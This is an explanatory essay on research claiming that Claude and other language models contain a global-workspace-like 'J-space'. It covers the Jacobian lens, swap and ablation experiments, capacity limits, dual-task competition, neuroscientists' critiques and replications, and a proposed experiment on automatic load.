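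A limited workspace is better evidence of conscious access than of conscious experience. For this reason, *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) restricts its claims about the theory to access, though it notes that some of the theory's proponents question whether access and experience are distinct. In an earlier paper on their machine, *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, Blum and Blum (2021) concede that their definitions do not prove the machine is conscious in the usual sense. They rely instead on similarities between it and people, such as the reasons both can miss a change in a scene.

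Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that researchers could also look for similarities in behaviour, for instance by testing whether an AI system shows an attentional blink. In a machine with a built-in workspace, a blink might reflect little more than the number of slots its programmer chose. The test would be more informative in systems not designed around a workspace, such as the vision-language models studied in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026). That paper reports workspace-like functions in these models but does not claim that they are conscious.

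## A workspace found inside language models

Training can produce something like a workspace even when nobody designs one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied Claude, a family of language models from their employer, Anthropic. They found that Claude can report and reason with a small part of its internal activity, while much of its routine processing does not need that part. They could also rewrite this activity mid-task, which nobody can do with a person's thoughts. This allows a direct test of whether automatic processing depends on the workspace, although it is harder to test whether the two compete.

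A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces one token at a time. Claude is a transformer, a network that passes each token through a stack of layers. Each token's position has a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The stream identifies little more than the current token at the first layer, but by the last layer it determines the next token. Layers can copy information from earlier positions to later ones through a process called attention.

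### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens translates the residual stream at a middle layer into a ranked list of tokens. The idea is to find out which tokens the model would become more likely to produce, now or later, if the stream changed slightly at that point. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. Gurnee and colleagues calculated one for each of 1,000 samples of text and took the average:

*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*.

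Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the residual stream at layer *l* and position *t*, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. To read a stream *h* at layer *l*, they calculate

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(*l*) · *h*)).

*J*(*l*) · *h* estimates what the stream would contribute to the last layer, and "norm" rescales the result. *W* is the model's own table for converting the last layer into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

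Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular text. If a pattern of activity raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one text and lowers it by 3 in another, its average effect is zero. A pattern that raises the score by 1 in both texts has an average effect of 1, so the lens associates it with "spider".

Each token in the vocabulary thus has its own direction in the residual stream. The J-space is the part of the stream that can be reproduced by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It encodes words that the model is poised to say, whether or not it says them. For example, when Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer.

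To swap two words, the researchers measure how strongly the stream points in each word's direction, then exchange the two values. If the values were 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", they become 1 and 5, and the rest of the stream stays the same. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 legs to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments.

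The researchers tested whether any representation of a spider would work as well as one in the J-space. They built representations of the unspoken step without using the lens, and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed 61 per cent of the answers. Swapping the outside part changed 28 per cent, and only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped its effects from re-entering the J-space.

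### Tasks that survive a rewritten workspace

If automatic tasks do not need the workspace, changing its contents should not affect them. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. They found the same pattern across eight passages.

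"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, including those that did not depend on it. Content related to a task can therefore take up room in the workspace even when the task does not depend on the workspace. The test was limited because the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so Claude could still have taken the language from the passage itself.

A second test closes this gap because it applied the swap at every position. To break lines at a consistent width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. Claude did this well when it continued a passage, yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for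 the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The count evidently guides line breaks from outside the J-space and enters it when a question requires it. Similarly, a driver may hold a steady speed without thinking about it and still be able to estimate the speed when a passenger asks.

The researchers also used ablation, which means removing part of a model's activity. At each token, they removed the ten strongest word directions across a band of layers, except those for words Claude was about to produce. The heaviest ablation reduced Claude's accuracy on two-step questions from almost perfect to nearly zero. Ablation hardly affected its performance on multiple-choice questions, judgments of sentiment or finding an answer in a given text. For most ordinary text, Claude's next-token predictions also changed much less than its answers to two-step questions. Ablation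 impaired Claude's performance on mathematics problems less when Claude could write out its working, presumably because it could then use results in the text instead of holding them in the J-space.

Some of these results do not match what people would call automatic. Translation and summarising suffered badly, while answering exam questions did not. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could be a working definition of automaticity in language models. But under that definition, concluding that automatic tasks bypass the workspace would be circular. The line breaks are better evidence because they are routine by any standard.

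Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, suggests why some content stays outside the workspace. His comments appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. He suggests that a standard direction for a concept is helpful when many parts of a model produce and use it, but that two parts can use a private format if only one produces the concept and only the other uses it. This resembles the difference between links that a brain assembles on demand and fixed links that it builds through practice.

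### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues measured capacity by reconstructing the residual stream from word directions, adding directions until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, they typically reached this point at about 25 directions. Together, these directions never explained more than 10 per cent of the stream's variance beyond what random directions explained.

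Several of the 25 directions can belong to one idea. After Claude had read only "shark", the lens already showed "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine". To count separate ideas, the researchers gave Claude lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present at a time across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after Claude had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. Eight animals stayed in the J-space until the list switched to colours, when a single colour displaced most of them.

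Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, conclude that the workspace's contents may be closer to a single "state of mind" than to dozens of separate items. This fits Baars's blackboard, which holds one coherent message at a time. It fits less well with Claude holding six unrelated words, although Claude did this partly by keeping different words in different layers.

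### Two silent tasks at once

In the experiment most relevant to divided attention, the researchers asked Claude to copy a sentence while concentrating on two other things. In one condition, these were two unrelated concepts, citrus fruits and farm animals, and in the other, they were a concept and a calculation, such as citrus fruits and 3² − 2. None of this appeared in the copied sentence, so the researchers looked for it with the lens.

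The two concepts could appear at the same token. At the "ook" in "crookedly", for example, citrus and farm-animal words alternated in the ranking, and neither concept appeared at the next word, "on". The concept and the calculation usually appeared at different tokens, with citrus words at "ook" and the answer, seven, at "on".

For tokens where one task's content was among the top ten words in the lens, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how often the other task's content was there too. As a control, they took the second task's content from a different prompt, in which Claude had only one silent task:

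| Silent tasks | Both present at the same token | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a calculation | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The two concepts shared tokens about as often as they would by chance. The concept and the calculation shared tokens less than a third as often as the control.

Taking turns had little effect overall. The researchers counted the trials in which each task's content reached the top five words at any point in the sentence. The largest drop was for the calculated answer, which did so in 95 per cent of trials when Claude had only the calculation to do and in 72 per cent when it also had a concept to hold.

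This resembles the human refractory period in that a calculation temporarily keeps other content out. But the measure exaggerates competition, because a top-ten list has only ten places. If words about the calculation fill most of them, citrus words can drop out without becoming weaker. This limit cannot fully explain the result, since two concepts appeared in the list together almost as often as in the control. The fall to 72 per cent is also ambiguous. Claude did not have to give the answer, so it may have made less effort to calculate it or represented it in a form that the lens could not read.

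Copying was the automatic task, so any harm to it would be direct evidence of competition. The researchers do not report copying accuracy for this experiment. In a related one, Claude copied a sentence while trying to think, or not to think, about a single concept, and made no mistakes in any trial. But copying could get slightly worse without producing mistakes. If the probability that Claude assigned to the correct next token fell from 99.9 to 98 per cent, it would still normally copy the sentence perfectly. To detect such a drop, an experimenter would have to compare those probabilities with and without the silent tasks.

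### One stream with many directions

The residual stream carries both line-length counts and silent calculations. The J-space has no units of its own; each of its directions is a pattern across the same numbers that carry everything else. In this respect, Claude is closer to a brain with one shared core than to one with separate channels. Yet swapping the counts in the J-space did not move the line breaks.

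This is possible because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction that overlaps only slightly with the others. Suppose the stream has *d* dimensions and each active feature has a strength of 1 and a random direction. A layer reads a feature by measuring how far the stream points in that feature's direction. It gets 1 from the feature itself, plus a small positive or negative amount from each other active feature, typically about 1/√*d*. These amounts partly cancel, so *k* other features add noise of about

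√(*k*/*d*).

Now suppose that *d* is 4,096 and a layer treats a feature as present whenever the reading is above 0.5:

| Other active features | Noise | Chance of missing a feature that is present |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | Almost none |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5% |
| 1,600 | 0.63 | 21% |

With 25 other features, the layer can read each one almost perfectly even though they all share the stream, but with 400, errors become common. Dehaene and Naccache's claim that a model can pack concepts into shared dimensions "without interference" is only approximately true, and only while few features are active. This interference also grows gradually, whereas a central bottleneck makes one task wait for another.

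A real model's directions are learned, not random. Training can separate the directions of features that are often active together, and layers can learn to ignore weak readings, so the model may tolerate far more features than this example suggests.

Automatic content could also weaken the workspace through rescaling. In a standard transformer, each layer rescales the stream to a fixed size before processing it. Suppose workspace content contributes 10 units of variance and automatic content contributes 90. If the automatic content doubles to 180 units, the total rises from 100 to 190. Rescaling then multiplies every signal by √(100/190), which makes the workspace content about 27 per cent weaker. The two kinds of content could compete this way even if their directions did not overlap.

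Workspace content seems to have some routes of its own between tokens, although it shares the stream at each token with everything else. Attention works through many units called heads, each of which copies certain kinds of information from earlier positions. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1 per cent of middle-layer heads that best relayed J-space content. The rate at which Claude reported a concept that the researchers had injected into its activity fell from 54 to 9 per cent. But its most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent when they switched off random heads.

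### Commentary from neuroscientists

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark because it gives researchers a version of the workspace hypothesis they can test in detail. They also stress the differences from a brain. They expect the brain's workspace, unlike the J-space, to have its own neurons. Loops between brain areas can sustain a thought, but a transformer runs through its layers only once per token, so it can continue a line of thought only by drawing on earlier positions as it produces more text.

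They proposed several tests based on experiments with people, and Anthropic's researchers ran some of them before publishing:

- **Ignition.** Dehaene and Naccache suggested showing a model stimuli of gradually increasing strength. The researchers instead mixed the inputs for two country names in varying proportions. The early layers followed the mixture, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the network, activity mostly settled on one country or the other.
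- **Overriding an automatic response.** A sentence mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and Claude had to name either the country it described or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace left Claude able to name France but made it about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to avoid it.
- **Bridging a gap.** People seem to need awareness to associate two events separated by a delay. In a similar test for Claude, the first word of a sequence determined the last. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space harms this prediction when other words come in between, but not when the two words are adjacent.
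- **Local and global patterns.** After hearing AAAAB several times, people can expect the final B even though A has always followed A up to that point. Dehaene and Naccache suggest testing whether a model needs its J-space to learn the whole pattern.

The ignition result is promising but incomplete. It shows that one interpretation wins in a choice between two countries, whereas the original proposal concerns whether a faint stimulus enters the workspace at all. The second result closely parallels Baars's driver who forgets to stop at the grocery store, because resisting the automatic response requires the workspace, while producing it does not.

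### Other criticisms and replications

Processes can compete for a workspace only if there is a single workspace. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, are not yet convinced that Claude has one. They distinguish three claims. The weakest is that a model can report some of its representations and reason with them. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has. The strongest is that the stream connects specialised modules, as in global workspace theory.

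Butlin and colleagues find the evidence for the weakest claim strong and the evidence for a unified stream inconclusive. If representations used in arithmetic and in creative writing become accessible through unrelated mechanisms, they may not share a limited capacity. They also question the capacity measurements, because the lens can detect only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and a model might hold many others at the same time.

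This objection also applies to the dual-task experiment, but that experiment provides some evidence against separate mechanisms. If calculations and concepts used entirely separate mechanisms, they should have shared tokens at the control rate, as two concepts did.

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They reproduced the swaps that change what a model reports, though the effect was weak. They had moderate success when they instructed the model to hold something in mind, and tests with different languages also worked. In two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the unspoken step, possibly because the questions were too easy. Tests of poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or a less capable model. The arithmetic failure matters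 here because the strongest sign of competition in Claude involved a calculation.

Huang and Wang extended the lens to models that process images as well as text. One part of the lens reads concepts from patches of an image before the model combines them with a question, and another part reads them afterwards. The question changed which concepts were most accessible, for instance whether the object or its colour ranked higher. During training, concepts became readable early, but the model only later became reliable at selecting the right ones for a question. Having information available and selecting it therefore seem to be partly separate abilities. Researchers could also use such a lens to run Dehaene and Naccache's original ignition test, by showing a model the same picture at many levels of contrast.

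### Varying the automatic load

In the dual-task experiment, the automatic task stayed the same while the silent tasks changed. To find out whether automatic processing takes capacity from the workspace, an experimenter would have to vary the automatic task and keep the silent task the same.

The model could copy a text while silently doing a calculation that determines one of the words it has to write. One number in the calculation should appear only in the text, just before that word, so that the model cannot finish the calculation in advance. The experimenter would then add routine demands to the copying, such as keeping lines to a fixed width, closing several sets of brackets and following an unusual spelling system, without changing the length of the text or the difficulty of the calculation.

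Each routine demand would first need to pass the line-length test. The model should still handle the demand normally when the experimenter rewrites the J-space, and the demand should leave no content there. Otherwise, any interference might arise inside the workspace. The main measure would be how often the model writes the correct word, because the lens may miss part of the workspace. About 350 calculations at each level of load should be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 72 to 62 per cent.

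| How automatic and workspace processing are related | Expected effect of more automatic load |
|---|---|
| They have separate channels | The calculation stays accurate |
| They share the capacity of the whole stream | Accuracy falls gradually, whatever the routine demands are |
| They overlap only in particular directions | Accuracy falls only with demands that use directions close to those of the calculation |
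| They take turns | Accuracy holds if there is time, but the calculation moves to less busy tokens |

The experimenter should also vary the difficulty of the calculation and measure the probability that the model assigns to each copied token, because one task might interfere with the other but not the reverse.

If accuracy fell, a further test could help identify the cause. The experimenter could replace the routine demands with meaningless activity, injected into the stream outside the J-space and as strong as the activity those demands had produced. If accuracy fell just as much, the stream was probably too crowded. If it fell only a little, the routine demands and the calculation probably both needed something specific, such as the same attention heads.
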